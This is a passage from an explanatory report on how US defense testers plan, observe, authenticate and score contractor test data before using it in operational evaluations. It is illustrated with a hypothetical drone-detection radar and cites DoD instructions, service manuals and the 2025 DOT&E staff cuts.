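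The rule on missing data is stricter. If the team loses, corrupts or never collects required data, the test "is not complete" unless DOT&E waives the related requirement. If a recorder fails on two of twelve required drone flights, the agency can't report the other ten as the full test, but it can repeat the two flights or ask for a waiver. The missing flights may not be typical, because a power surge that stops the recorder may also have upset the radar.

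These rules apply to operational tests, live fire tests and simulation runs, but not to a contractor's own test, even one that the concept names. If the company's recorder fails in May, no clause makes its test incomplete, and it can report the ten flights it has. The service test agency therefore has to put a similar rule in the concept, and the program office has to support it in the contract. They might agree that the company must report every change and every lost run, and that a measure with missing runs stays open until the agency accepts the remaining runs or the company repeats the missing ones.

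The Department of Defense requires a readiness review before the operational test, which also gives the testers a chance to find gaps. The review covers the contractor, developmental and integrated test results and whether they qualify for operational purposes. If the reviewers reject the May flights at that point, the agency can still add drone flights to its own test. After the test, the soldiers, drones and jammers needed for those flights will have left.

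### What agreeing beforehand prevents

Suppose the Army requires the radar to detect 90 percent of low-flying drones. The radar detects 95 percent over flat ground and 65 percent over hills, and it will defend an area that is half flat and half hilly. Its true detection rate there is 80 percent, so it should fail. An honest company could still produce a passing result in several ways.

The contractor could choose favorable conditions. If it flies 18 of its 20 drones over flat ground, perhaps because the flat range is closer to the factory, the expected result is 92 percent. A test concept that requires ten flights over each kind of ground removes that choice.

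The company could also stop the test when the results look good. Suppose it picks the ground for each flight at random, so that the radar has an 80 percent chance of detecting each drone. If the company has to fly all 20 drones and report the total, the radar has about a 21 percent chance of scoring at least 90 percent. If the company may stop after the tenth flight or any later one, as soon as the running score is at least 90 percent, the chance rises to about 41 percent. The company might stop early for a respectable reason, such as saving money on a test that seemed finished, and still double a poor radar's chance of passing.

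The company could also define success after seeing the results. A radar may show a drone for one second, lose it and find it again ten seconds later. An analyst who has already seen the scores may conclude in good faith that the first second counts as a detection. But an air-defense crew needs a track steady enough to aim with, and the service test agency can write that requirement into the criteria before anyone knows which definition would favor the radar.

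Engineers can still do their own work after agreeing on these points. The contractor's objective comes first under the 2024 definition of integrated testing, and a company that notices a burning smell in the transmitter should stop the test. The agreement only has to require that the interrupted run stay in the record and that the evaluator decide whether it counts.

Agreeing on a plan beforehand protects much less against tests that the government doesn't know about. A company can rehearse the drone route privately, adjust its software until the radar does well there, and then run the agreed test exactly as written. Changing the route at short notice helps, and so does a contract that covers rehearsals, but a company that rehearses at its own expense may not have to give the government any record of it. An approved plan can also be flawed. For example, if the planners forgot to include rain,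 the test won't show how the radar works in rain, even if everyone follows the plan.

### Can evaluators who plan a test still judge it?

An evaluator who helped choose the drone routes in May might find it hard to write in December that the routes were too easy, because they would be partly criticizing their own work. People who spend years planning with a program office may also come to share its view of which problems are serious. The program manager, who has the most to lose from a bad report, charters the working group where much of this planning happens.

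The Department of Defense has the parties plan the test together but judge the results separately. The service test agency and DOT&E's staff each analyze the data for themselves, and neither answers to the program manager. The department also does not list the contractor among the working group's required members.

Having two teams analyze the same recordings separately is a good way to catch errors made after the test, such as an arithmetic mistake, an omitted run or a generous reading of a doubtful track. It does little to protect against errors in the test plan, because both teams have the same recordings. For example, if no drone flew in the rain, neither team can calculate how the radar would have performed in those conditions.

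DOT&E's independence from the service test agency doesn't fully solve this problem either. DOT&E approves the operational test plan as adequate before the test, then reports on whether the test was adequate. If it approved too few flights, it has to criticize its own decision in that report.

The T-7A gives some reason to think that early involvement does not stop testers from raising problems. A detachment of the Air Force's operational test center gave feedback throughout Boeing's initial design work and early tests. DOT&E counted 41 recommendations in the center's five reports on the aircraft and agreed with them. A year later, DOT&E found 37 still open. DOT&E had also monitored the developmental tests, but it still refused to use the prototype data in its final evaluation.

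Neither fact settles the matter, because nobody knows what a more distant agency would have recommended, and it is easy to reject data from an aircraft that is plainly different from the one on order. Staying independent is harder for an evaluator when the right aircraft flew under conditions that the evaluator had approved but that turned out to be too mild.

Keeping testers at a distance also has drawbacks. Officials at the Air Force Test Center, which runs developmental tests, told GAO that testers traditionally did not share their findings until they had signed the final report, so programs took longer to start fixing faults. An operational tester who stays away until the company has finished testing also has no say in whether the company flies the drones over hills.

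Shared planning is therefore worth some loss of independence when the contractor's data will supplement a dedicated test, because the later test gives the evaluators a chance to discover what they forgot. The case for shared planning is weaker when the data will replace a measurement in that test. Before the agency drops the measurement, someone who took no part in the planning should review the test conditions, and the planners should record which ones they left out and why. DOT&E would be the natural source of a reviewer, but after its staff cuts it may have few people left who did not work on the plan.

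## Watch the test and record how the data were made

A test plan describes what the company intends to do. During the test, the weather may change, a drone may fly off course, or an engineer may replace a faulty part. Later, somebody cleans and summarizes the recordings before the evaluator sees them. Any of this can change what a result means, and an evaluator who wasn't at the test can learn of it only from an observer or from the record that comes with the data.

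### What the record has to contain

Testers call this record the data pedigree. Under paragraph 3.8 of DoDI 5000.98, the Department of Defense requires programs to keep the pedigree transparent and to include:

- a brief description of the data, with the conditions and context in which the team collected them
- every departure from the agreed test plan
- every step in processing the data
- a data dictionary, which explains each data field in plain English
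- a unique identifier for everything and everyone in the data, such as each vehicle or operator
- a contact who answers questions about the dataset and maintains it

Each of these items can change a verdict, including those that seem like routine paperwork. A column headed "range" might give the distance along the ground or the straight-line distance to the drone, and evaluators need the data dictionary to know which. Identifiers matter because 20 flights against one radar set reveal less about the production line than four flights against each of five sets, and evaluators can't tell the two tests apart without serial numbers.

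The processing steps deserve the closest reading, because an honest analyst can change the result there without altering any measurements. Suppose the company flies 20 drones and the radar detects 16, or 80 percent. The analyst needs each drone's position to work out the ranges, and the drones send their positions by radio. The analyst drops every flight with gaps in the position data, which is a common way to clean a dataset. But the hills that hid three of the four missed drones from the radar also blocked their radio signals, so those three flights are dropped and the score becomes 16 out of 17, or 94 percent. The radar then appears to meet a 90 percent requirement that it fails. If the record lists the step, an evaluator can put the three flights back.

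The department does not list the configuration of the item tested among the mandatory entries, although the 2020 instruction explicitly required it. A program's data management plan "may also include" the hardware, software and firmware, along with outside software components and the development environment. An evaluator could argue that the configuration is mandatory anyway, since the record must include all relevant metadata (information about the data), but a company could read the same paragraph and leave the configuration out.

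Another reason for a program to require a record of the configuration is that hardware or software may change after a test. The service test agency then has to review whether data it has already accepted still apply, and it can't do that without knowing which version produced them.

### A record with one gap

The record below describes a hypothetical drone flight from the radar company's May tests. The company has filled in every item the department lists by name.

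| Item | Company's entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Flight 14 of 20, 19 May, 09:40 to 09:58 |
| Data | Radar recording, drone position log, video of the operator's screen |
| Equipment | Radar set 003, with production antenna, transmitter and processor |
| Software | Engineers installed an update at 07:30 that morning. No version number. **This gap bars the run.** |
| Conditions | Hilly ground, route C, light rain, no jamming; drone at 75 meters and 70 kilometers an hour |
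| People | Operators 11 and 12, soldiers with two weeks' training; engineer 04 sat in the cabin and gave no help |
| Departures from the plan | Flight started 40 minutes late; drone flew 15 meters too high |
| Processing | Analyst corrected the recorder's clock by 0.8 seconds and matched the radar track to the drone's log; removed no data |
| Data dictionary | "Detection range": straight-line distance to the drone when the first track of at least five seconds begins |
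| Contact | The company's test data manager, with telephone number |
| Result | Detection range of 11.4 kilometers |

The missing version number matters because the update may have changed how strong an echo must be before the radar shows it as a drone. With a lower threshold, the radar shows drones sooner but also shows more birds. The 11.4 kilometers could therefore describe the radar the Army will receive, or a version with so many false alarms that no crew would tolerate it. The evaluator cannot tell which from the rest of the record.

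The company may still be able to show which software version the radar was running. If the radar automatically logs its version each time it starts, the company can hand over the log and the evaluator can count the flight. An engineer's memory is much weaker evidence, especially months later, when the engineer knows which version did better. If no log exists, the evaluator has to set aside every flight from 07:30 that day until someone next recorded the version.

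The drone's height is a smaller problem. A drone that flies 15 meters too high comes into view over a ridge sooner, so the result probably makes the radar look slightly better than it is. But the company recorded the height, so the evaluator can compare the flight with others at that height or leave it out of the average.

Rejecting every incomplete record would waste good data, so the evaluator has to ask whether the missing item could have changed the particular measure, and can check this in the table of conditions in the test master plan. For example, if the company forgot to note the wind when it weighed the radar, the recorded weight is still usable.

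### What an observer can catch

A record contains only what somebody remembered, or chose, to write down, so the Department of Defense also sends people to watch tests. Under paragraph 3.3.d of DoDI 5000.98, service test agencies are to work their people and tools into the development schedule so that they can observe contractor, developmental and live fire tests and collect the data that apply to their own evaluation. The department states this purpose but gives the observers no checklist. At the radar test, they could usefully look for at least four things.

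An observer can catch repairs that nobody else records. Suppose a technician replaces a radar's power supply between flights. The company's engineers may consider this routine maintenance, and the radar then appears to have run for 60 hours without a failure, when it actually ran for 30 hours, failed, and ran for another 30. If an observer notes the time and asks for the part number, evaluators can count the failure, which changes the reliability estimate by a factor of about two.

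Coaching is harder to detect afterwards. Suppose a company engineer sitting behind the operator says, "Watch the left side of the ridge," and the operator reports the drone ten seconds sooner. The engineer has broken no rule, because the restriction on company staff applies to operational tests and this is the company's own test. But the reporting time no longer measures how quickly a crew can report a drone without help. The radar recording won't include the hint, so catching it requires an observer or a microphone in the cabin.

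Repeated runs can distort a score more than either. Suppose the radar has a 65 percent chance of detecting a drone on each flight of a hilly route. If the company flies each route three times and reports the best attempt, it has about a 96 percent chance of reporting a detection, even though every reported flight really happened. An observer can catch this just by counting takeoffs and comparing the count with the number of flights in the data.

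Engineers may also change settings between tests. They might turn the radar's sensitivity up for the drone flights and down for the false-alarm trial, and get a good result both times. Both results are accurate, but a crew in the field has to choose one setting, and no single setting produces both. An observer can photograph the settings screen before each run.

An agency with few people can send observers to some of the runs. If engineers made unrecorded changes on four of 20 flights and an observer attended five flights chosen at random, the observer would have about a 72 percent chance of being there for at least one of the changes. If they made a change on only one flight, the chance would be 25 percent. Random visits are therefore a decent way to find a habit, but they will probably miss a single lapse. These figures assume that the engineers behave the same way whether or not anyone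 is watching. That's a fair assumption if they are careless, but a company that wants to hide something can make its changes when no observer is present.

### What happens out of sight

An observer can watch every minute of a test and still miss problems. The company may have built ten radars and brought the best one. It may load new software over a network connection without anyone touching the radar. The observer can check the version number on the screen, but that doesn't show what the software does. An analyst may also drop flights with gaps in the position data, working in an office a week after the test. Dropped flights are much easier to detect if the observer leaves the site with a copy of the unprocessed recordings.

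One observer also can't watch every part of a test. The radar cabin, the drone's launch site and the jammer may be kilometers apart, so an observer in the cabin has to rely on the jammer crew's report of how much power they used.

What observers notice also depends on what they know. An electronic warfare specialist who sees an engineer narrow the receiver's frequency band just before a jamming run will ask why, while someone who has spent a career testing trucks may not record the change.

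These are good reasons to want observers, but they come from reasoning about how tests work, not from measuring how often observers catch problems. They also suggest that records and observers make up for each other's weaknesses, since automatic logs are better for detecting software changes and a person in the cabin is more likely to notice a whispered hint.

### What each service asks for

In a joint memorandum of May 2019, the four service test agencies committed to being involved from the start of a program and to using all test events to meet contractor, developmental and operational objectives. The Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force (OPTEVFOR) reproduces these principles in its *Operational Test and Evaluation Manual* (2021), which notes that DOT&E endorsed them.

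The services have stated their conditions for using data from shared or outside tests differently. The Navy's condition comes from the OPTEVFOR manual, and the Marine Corps' comes from the 2021 *Operational Test & Evaluation Manual* of the Marine Corps Operational Test and Evaluation Activity (MCOTEA). The Army and Air Force conditions are as Wilson and colleagues described them in 2010, and either service may have revised its rule since. The table's last column applies each condition to the hypothetical radar.

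| Service | Stated condition | What the radar company would need to offer |
|---|---|---|
| Army (2003) | A combined event takes place under operational conditions | Flights over realistic ground, with soldiers at the controls |
| Navy (2021) | Testers use all "qualified" data, regardless of source | A record full enough for testers to judge whether the data qualify |
| Air Force (2009) | Testers can verify that the data are accurate and applicable | Unprocessed recordings, and the configuration of the set |
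| Marine Corps (2021) | For programs under oversight, DOT&E approves integrated test plans before testers carry them out | A test plan early enough for DOT&E to review it |

The Marine Corps applies its control before the test, and the Air Force can apply its own afterward. The Navy's commitment sounds the most generous, but its generosity depends on what its testers count as qualified. The Marine Corps also encourages input from outside parties, such as a contractor's argument that its data are good, but never lets those parties take part directly in its testers' decisions.

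None of the four conditions, as worded, settles whether an observer must attend. The department's general rule requires all four services to observe contractor and developmental tests. But the department sets no minimum number of visits, and nothing in DoDI 5000.98 bars data from a test that no service tester watched. An agency that wants an observer present for a particular measure has to put that requirement in its own test concept.

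### Watching a software pipeline

Software developers test their code with a pipeline, an automated sequence of checks that may run thousands of tests a night. An observer can't watch these tests as they would watch a drone flight, so they have to look at how the pipeline works.

Paragraph 5.5.c of DoDI 5000.98 covers programs on the Department of Defense's software acquisition pathway, which must deliver new capabilities at least once a year. The department wants service testers to monitor the tests throughout the pipeline until they understand the results well enough to trust them. For each new increment, even one that nobody plans to field, the testers should observe the testing, decide which data apply to the operational evaluation, and identify gaps for later tests to fill. They also confirm the pedigree of the test process and monitor the release of new software to the live system.

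Suppose the radar company replays 2,000 recorded drone flights through its tracking software every night. The pipeline automatically repeats any failed test up to three times and shows a pass if one attempt succeeds. Developers often do this because a test computer sometimes stalls for reasons unrelated to the code. But if the tracking software loses a drone one time in three, the same rule hides the fault almost completely. The morning's results will show a row of passes, but an observer can find the repeats by reading the pipeline's settings.

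The department asks for all this only "as resources allow," so a short-staffed agency can skip it and still comply. But regardless of resources, service test agencies must independently verify, validate and accredit any automated test tool that supplies data for an operational evaluation. For the radar, an agency with no time to sit with the developers would still have to establish that the nightly replay measures what the company thinks it measures.

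### When documents can replace a test

In a penetration test, authorized attackers, called a red team, try to break into a system's network. In 2010 some programs believed they had to hold this test during the initial operational test. Gilmore, then the Director, corrected them in a memo of 4 November, DOT&E's *Clarification of Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Information Assurance* (2010). He encouraged programs to test earlier, as soon as the system was running on its operational network.

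He also let programs use the results of a penetration test conducted within one year, "even if by another entity," instead of running a new test. The program needed enough information to understand the threat that the testers had imitated and to verify that the test was adequate. The service test agency still had to assess the results itself in its report on the initial operational test.

A two-page certificate that the red team found no critical weaknesses wouldn't meet Gilmore's condition. To understand the threat, an evaluator needs to know what access the attackers started with, how long they had, which tools they used and which parts of the network were off limits. Three days of attacks from outside the network, for example, don't show what an enemy with a stolen password could do. To judge whether the test was adequate, the evaluator also needs a list of the attacks that failed.

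The memo also covers how strong the simulated threat should be. If the system being tested connects to more sensitive ones, Gilmore expected the attackers to imitate the threat to those systems. So if the radar connects to an air-defense network, testing it as a stand-alone trailer probably isn't enough, however well the test is documented.

The one-year limit is easier to apply but cruder. Old tests are less reliable because attack methods change, but the software can change too, and the memo sets no condition about that. If the company replaced the radar's operating system in April, a penetration test from March would meet the limit but be almost worthless. A sensible evaluator would check both the test's age and what has changed since. Gilmore wrote the memo 14 years before the current instruction, so a program office should confirm with DOT&E that the memo still applies.

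Documents can replace attendance in this case partly because a good red team records what it does as it goes. Documents could also replace attendance for measuring the radar's weight or restart time, but not the crew's set-up time, because much of what matters there happens between people and isn't recorded.

### Who is left to watch

Service testers must observe tests, and DOT&E's staff monitor the programs on its oversight list and attend some tests. GAO examined how the 2025 staff cuts affect this work in report GAO-26-108859, of 30 June 2026. The department cut the office's authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30, then restored some. The office had 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times, and still had 45 in January 2026.

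DOT&E's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programs had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and DOT&E decided others no longer needed its oversight. The list fell by 35 percent, but civilian positions fell by 64 percent, even after the partial recovery. There are now 3.8 programs per civilian position, up from 2.1. This ratio is rough because the positions include administrative staff and exclude military officers.

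The staff losses were also uneven. According to GAO, the land warfare group, which would probably oversee an Army radar, went from 19 positions to 5. The cyber group went from 10 to 9, so DOT&E may be better able to review a red team's report than to send someone to watch a radar test. Action officers, the staff who follow individual programs, told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. Military Times reports that they named electronic warfare as one of the gaps. An officer in that position is less likely to question the engineer who narrows the frequency band.

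The remaining staff also had trouble getting at the data for about two months. The reorganization halted work under a support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization that manages the department's raw test data for DOT&E. Even a careful record of a company's drone flights is no use to an evaluator who can't open it. GAO asked whether the department needs its own data repository, so that one contract can't cut off access again.

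Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department's reasons in a memo of 27 May 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office that made it harder to deploy the best systems quickly. He expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year. The office would keep doing the work the law requires and could ask for contractor support again after 60 days.

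This argument has some merit. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes, and a second set of analysts adds time and cost. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials thought the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer.

Members of the House and Senate armed services committees are much more critical. In a letter of 12 August 2026 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), they complain that the department has provided no analysis to justify the cuts. They also report that all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports were gone from its website by 31 July. Without these reports, people outside the government will find it harder to learn when DOT&E refuses a contractor's data, as it did with the T-7A prototypes.

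Action officers warned GAO that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but Military Times notes that GAO did not confirm any such case. This harm would take years to show, and an untested weakness does not appear in any report until someone runs into it.

### Why the published counts differ

Press accounts of the cuts disagree, mostly because they count different things. Military Times (2025) reported that the office had 94 people before the cuts, 82 of them civilians, and a defense official put the reduction at more than 50 percent. That figure compares the whole staff, including officers, with the 30 civilians and 15 military personnel in Hegseth's plan. GAO counted authorized civilian positions, some of them vacant, which fell from 126 to 30, or by 76 percent. The 45 positions that GAO counted in January 2026 are all civilian, so they differ from the 45 people in Hegseth's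 plan.

Two differences remain. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the 126 positions were filled, 24 more than the 82 civilians in the earlier account. Some civilians at DOT&E were employees of the military services, so perhaps only one count includes them. GAO's own breakdown by warfare area adds up to only 89 positions for May 2025, perhaps because it omits two directorates the department abolished.

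Sources also disagree about the size of the oversight list. Breaking Defense reports 173 programs before the removals, but GAO's table shows 265 in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025, a drop of 92. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from the advocacy group Project On Government Oversight, counts 99 removals. The drop of 92 and the count of 99 could both be right if DOT&E added seven programs in the same period.

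### Where to send the observers

The oversight list leaves out many programs, including most of those on the faster route for prototypes and quick fielding. In February 2026 it covered 15 of about 110 programs on that route, according to Military Times. For the rest, the service test agency is the only independent observer, and the August letter refers to cuts in the services' test capabilities too.

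A service test agency with two people to spare for the radar's May tests should therefore assign both to the drone flights over hills. One should sit in the cabin with the soldiers, and the other should stand at the launch site and count takeoffs. The clear-air flights need automatic logs of the software version and settings, and perhaps one unannounced visit. Nobody needs to watch the company weigh the radar, since anyone can weigh it again.

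## Authenticate and score the data

After a test, the evaluator has to make two easily confused decisions: whether the data are a true record of what happened (authentication), and whether and how those events count toward the evaluation (scoring).

Suppose a truck backs into the radar's antenna and the radar stops. If the video, the maintenance log and the radar's own recording all agree, the record is authentic, but the accident isn't evidence of how often the radar breaks down. Or suppose an engineer remembers that a power supply failed "sometime in the second week." That would count as a failure if it happened, but nobody can authenticate it. If the same people decide both whether a record is authentic and whether it counts, an analyst who thinks a failure shouldn't count against the radar may delete it as bad data, and nobody can then dispute that judgment.

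### The data authentication group

Paragraph 3.8 of DoDI 5000.98 refers to a data authentication group, a panel that checks test data before evaluators use them for the record, but doesn't specify who belongs to it. The U.S. Army's *Test and Evaluation Policy* (2006) bars the contractor's staff from attending the group's sessions on their own system, even as observers. The Army issued a newer edition in 2018, so a program office should check the current wording.

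For the radar, a sensible group might include an analyst from the service test agency, an engineer who knows the range's instruments, a soldier who has used similar radars, and someone from the program office who knows the design. The analyst should lead because the program office has a stake in the result.

The Department of Defense expects testers to confirm that their data collection tools are valid, the system is in the required configuration, and all the expected raw data have arrived. In a long reliability run, the group could compare the radar's hour meter with the generator's log, then match every gap in the recordings to an entry in the maintenance log, because a ten-minute gap with no entry may be an unrecorded breakdown.

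The group also has to determine whether strange readings come from faulty instruments or from the radar being tested. Suppose the radar's track jumps 300 meters away from the drone's logged position. If the drone's position logger was wrong, the group can correct the position using the range's tracking camera or mark the flight as unusable. If the radar lost the drone and followed a bird, the jump is a test result and has to stay in the data. The two faults can look the same on a graph, so the group needs separate evidence that the instrument failed, such as a conflicting reading from a second instrument. If analysts could discard readings just for being implausible, they would throw out the radar's largest errors and keep the smaller ones.

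Weak data processing can prevent an operational test. The Army planned to test an upgrade to its intelligence analysis system in October 2022. DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* reports that DOT&E refused to approve the plan because the Army's means of collecting, processing and analyzing the data were inadequate. The Army instead ran a customer test, which the requesting office pays for and guides. DOT&E judged that test inadequate for measuring the system's performance.

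Once data have passed the group, the Department of Defense requires programs to mark them clearly, keep them apart from other data and leave them unchanged. If an engineer later cleans up one copy, the service test agency and DOT&E may get different answers and spend weeks finding out why. Freezing the data also guards against selective corrections, since people look harder for errors in results they dislike. Even if each correction is reasonable, correcting only failed runs will raise the radar's score.

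If someone later finds a real error, the safest course is to keep the original data and have the group approve a corrected copy, with the reason for the change attached. The scores belong in a separate file, so that a panel can reclassify an incident without changing the record of it.

### Write down what counts as a failure

Reliability scoring starts from a written definition of failure. A reliability guidebook from the U.S. Navy (2023) lists failure definitions and scoring criteria among the engineering activities that should improve a design throughout development. An old Army specification for the M199, the cannon of a 155mm howitzer, gives a detailed example of such criteria.

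The U.S. Army required the cannon to average at least 2,100 rounds between failures and wanted 80 percent confidence in that figure. If failures occur at a constant rate, showing this would take about 3,400 rounds with no failures, or about 6,300 with one. Counting a single incident as a failure could therefore nearly double the firing required, which gives everyone involved a reason to argue about whether it counts.

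The scorer follows a procedure set out in the U.S. Army's *Degraded modes of operation* and the U.S. Army's *Definitions*, two pages of the specification. The scorer records what happened, how many rounds the cannon had fired and what the repair required, and then asks a series of questions. A yes to any of them means no failure:

- Did the crew replace the part on schedule, before it failed?
- Did somebody depart from the procedures or the maintenance schedule in the manuals?
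- Did abuse, unrealistic operating conditions or an accident cause the malfunction?
- Did inspectors find it in the initial technical inspection, or catch it just starting in the final one?
- Did maintainers correct a fault that was just starting during scheduled maintenance of that part, without needing a higher level of maintenance?
- Did another reliability failure cause it?
- Was the cannon still safe, still performing acceptably, and still able to start and stop every mode of operation?
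- Could the crew fix it within five minutes, with the authority, tools and parts they already had?

The Army considered the cannon's performance acceptable if it could fire three rounds a minute at its fastest and one round every 90 seconds in sustained fire. If the cannon fell below either rate but the crew restored that rate within five minutes, the scorer did not count the drop as a failure.

Another page, the U.S. Army's *Scoring Criteria*, lists some incidents that do count. If a mechanic repairing one failure finds a second, unrelated failure, the second counts too. A failure caused by unclear instructions also counts, so a manufacturer can't blame soldiers for following a bad manual.

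The Army made these criteria a mandatory part of the specification, so any company that built the cannon could know in advance how the Army would count.

### A 1,000-hour run with nine incidents

Suppose the radar company runs a production set for 1,000 hours with soldiers at the controls. The Army requires an average of at least 300 hours between failures, and the test concept includes failure definitions like the cannon's. The data authentication group confirms the hours and nine incidents. The company counts two of the incidents as failures and reports 500 hours between failures. The scoring panel counts five and gets 200 hours, so the radar misses the requirement.

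The company and the panel agree on six of the nine incidents and disagree about the other three. They both count a burned-out transmitter and a seized antenna motor, each of which stopped the radar for hours. They exclude a scheduled filter change, a truck that hit the antenna, a loose cable that the crew reconnected in two minutes, and a power supply that overheated because the cooling fan had stopped.

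| Incident | Why the company leaves it out | Definition that settles it | Panel's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cooling fan stopped, and the radar shut down. | The company has since designed a stronger fan. | A failure counts against the configuration in which it happened, whatever the company changes later. | Failure |
| The operator's screen froze. A company engineer restarted the processor with a service laptop in four minutes. | The repair took less than five minutes. | The crew must be authorized and able to make the repair with their own tools and parts. | Failure |
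| The crew connected the generator to the wrong terminal, and the power unit burned out. | The crew made a mistake. | A failure counts if unclear instructions led to it. The drawing in the manual didn't show which terminal to use. | Failure |

The company would pass if the panel accepted any two of its three arguments. With three failures the average is 333 hours, but with four it is 250.

The Army will receive radars with the new fan, so, as the company argues, an average that includes the old fan's failure may be too pessimistic. But the company hasn't shown that the new fan is more reliable. If the old fan failed about once in 1,000 hours, a new fan that was no better would still have about a 37 percent chance of running 1,000 hours without a failure. That chance drops to 5 percent at about 3,000 hours. The company could accumulate those hours faster by running ten new fans for 300 hours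 each on a hot test bench, provided the bench reproduces the radar's dust and vibration.

The Department of Defense tells test planners to allow time and resources to verify corrections before the next test or decision. Until someone verifies the fan's correction, the panel should keep the score at 200 hours and report the planned correction beside it. The cannon's exclusions also don't cover faults that the manufacturer has since fixed. An exclusion for such faults would let a company remove almost any failure, because engineers can nearly always name a change that should prevent it. Here it would leave two incidents uncounted, the fan failure and the overheated power supply, since the panel left out the power supply only because it had already counted the fan.

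The frozen screen shows why the definition has to cover who makes the repair as well as how long it takes. Without the engineer, the soldiers would have had to wait for a technician, and the screen might have stayed frozen for two days instead of four minutes. If the company issued the laptop to crews and trained them to use it, later freezes might fall under the five-minute rule, but this one still counts because the crew in the test could not have fixed it.

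The generator incident is the hardest to score. If the manual had been clear, the panel would have charged the crew's mistake to nobody. That is reasonable for judging how well the company built the radar, but an operational evaluator also has to know whether a unit can keep it running. Soldiers with ordinary training will make mistakes again, so the evaluator should look at the excluded incidents too. Counting all nine gives one incident every 111 hours, which may be a better guide to how often the crew has to deal with a problem.

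The panel has to score the hours as carefully as the incidents. If the radar spent 250 of its 1,000 hours on standby, with the transmitter off and the antenna still, five failures in the remaining 750 hours average one failure every 150 hours. The Army handled a similar problem with the cannon by counting equivalent full charges, because a shot with a small propellant charge wears the barrel less.

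### Who decides, and who stays out of the room

If the cannon's procedure left an incident in doubt, the U.S. Army sent it to a scoring conference of the user, the developer and the tester. The developer was probably an Army office, not the manufacturer. A test document for the howitzer's prototype includes an artillery failure definition that carries the names of two Army commands, one responsible for equipment and the other for training and doctrine.

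The U.S. Army's 2006 regulation bars contractors from reliability scoring conferences on the same terms as it bars them from data authentication. The stated aim is to keep them from manipulating or influencing the operational test or other activities that feed into the evaluation. Scoring a contractor's own endurance run is one of those activities if the evaluator intends to use the result. The regulation also lets evaluators consider results from contractors' in-house tests, so a contractor can supply data but can't help score them.

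Its engineers can still explain a technical fault, because a panel that doesn't understand why the screen froze may classify the incident wrongly. The Army requires evaluators to hold these discussions separately from the scoring and says the developer should keep a written record of them. For the radar, the engineers might show that the processor had run out of memory, answer questions and leave. The panel would then decide whether the crew could have restarted it.

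The Department of Defense leaves much of the process open. It wants a scoring process in the service test agency's concept, and it also wants the program manager's test working group, which must have a subgroup on reliability and maintainability, to develop and implement scoring processes. The U.S. Air Force's *Capabilities-Based Test and Evaluation* (2021) now carries a notice that DoDI 5000.98 governs operational testing, so Air Force programs also have to reconcile these two requirements.

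Neither the department's paragraph on the test concept nor the cannon's procedure sets a voting rule. A simple majority would be risky because the user may badly want a new radar and the developer wants to finish the program, so they could outvote the tester on all three disputed incidents. Majority voting would also fit poorly with the Army's 2006 regulation, which calls for evaluators to have "professional and emotional detachment from the system" and places them outside both the developer's organization and the one that writes the requirements.

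It's better to let the panel advise and leave the final score to the service test agency. DOT&E does its own analysis anyway, so a vote can't bind it. If the members disagree about the generator, the agency can record each side's reasons and report the average with the incident (200 hours) and without it (250 hours). Readers can then see that the radar misses its requirement in either case.

### Criteria written after the results

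A panel that defines failure after the run has the same freedom as an analyst who defines detection after the flights. If the crew took nine minutes to make a repair, the panel could count it as a failure by setting a five-minute limit or excuse it by setting a ten-minute one. The Army reduced this freedom on another howitzer, the XM204, by basing its scoring criteria on a procedure it had already approved.

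Scorers can't foresee everything, though. The cannon's breech had a pad and rings that wore out. Scoring conferences in November 1973 considered whether crews should replace them on a schedule. The command representing the users wanted crews to keep each part until it was unserviceable, and wanted the replacements left out of the failure count. The command responsible for the cannon agreed, and the U.S. Army wrote the exclusion into the specification.

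This may well have been a late change, because scoring conferences normally meet to discuss incidents that have already happened. There was still a good reason for it, since a replacement schedule would have made crews discard usable parts just to keep replacements from counting as failures. The request also came from the users, who would have to use the worn parts. An exclusion that the manufacturer proposes after a bad week of testing deserves more suspicion. In either case, the panel should write the new rule in general terms, apply it to every earlier incident, and report what the average would have been without it.

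### When later changes undo accepted data

Data can pass both checks and then become irrelevant when the company changes the radar. Under paragraph 3.2.c(3) of DoDI 5000.98, the Department of Defense requires the scoring process to include a review of accepted data that later hardware or software changes may have "inadvertently affected." Engineers usually retest what they meant to change, so the review has to find the side effects.

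As a rule of thumb, a change matters for a given measure if the changed part contributes to that measure, or if nobody can show that it doesn't. A new antenna motor affects the reliability figure but not the time the processor takes to restart. Darker paint on the trailer doesn't affect clear-air detection range, but in the sun it may heat the electronics enough to cause failures. A new tracking program affects detection of drones over hills.

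Software changes are harder to judge because programs share a processor and memory. An update to the operator's display might slow the tracking program even if the tracking code is unchanged. The Department of Defense requires the test master plan to include a plan for regression testing, repeating earlier tests after a change to check that nothing has broken. For the radar, the testers could replay recorded drone flights through the new software and then fly a few drones over the same routes. A few flights would probably reveal a halving of the detection range, but not a 5 percent drop.

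How much checking is enough depends on how far the result exceeds the requirement. If the radar detects drones at 11.4 kilometers and the Army requires 6, a 5 percent loss of range wouldn't change the verdict, so a few flights are enough. If the Army requires 11, the same loss would make the radar fail, so the testers need many more flights or a new test.

The evaluator can review only the changes the company reports, and the company is usually the first to judge whether a manufacturing change is major enough to report. The contract should therefore require the company to list every change to hardware, software and suppliers since each accepted test. The service test agency can check the list before the readiness review.

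Requalification also has to treat good and bad results alike. If the company argues that the new fan makes the old fan's failure irrelevant, none of the 1,000 hours count as evidence about the fan, including those when it ran perfectly. The hours still count for the transmitter and the antenna motor, unless the stronger fan changes how hot they run.

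## Combine accepted data with operational results

The scoring panel counted five failures in the radar company's 1,000-hour run, or one every 200 hours. Suppose the Army requires an average of 120 hours between failures, instead of the 300 in the earlier example, so the radar passes on the company's data. The service test agency then runs production sets for 200 hours in its own operational test and counts three failures, or one every 67 hours, so the radar fails on the agency's data.

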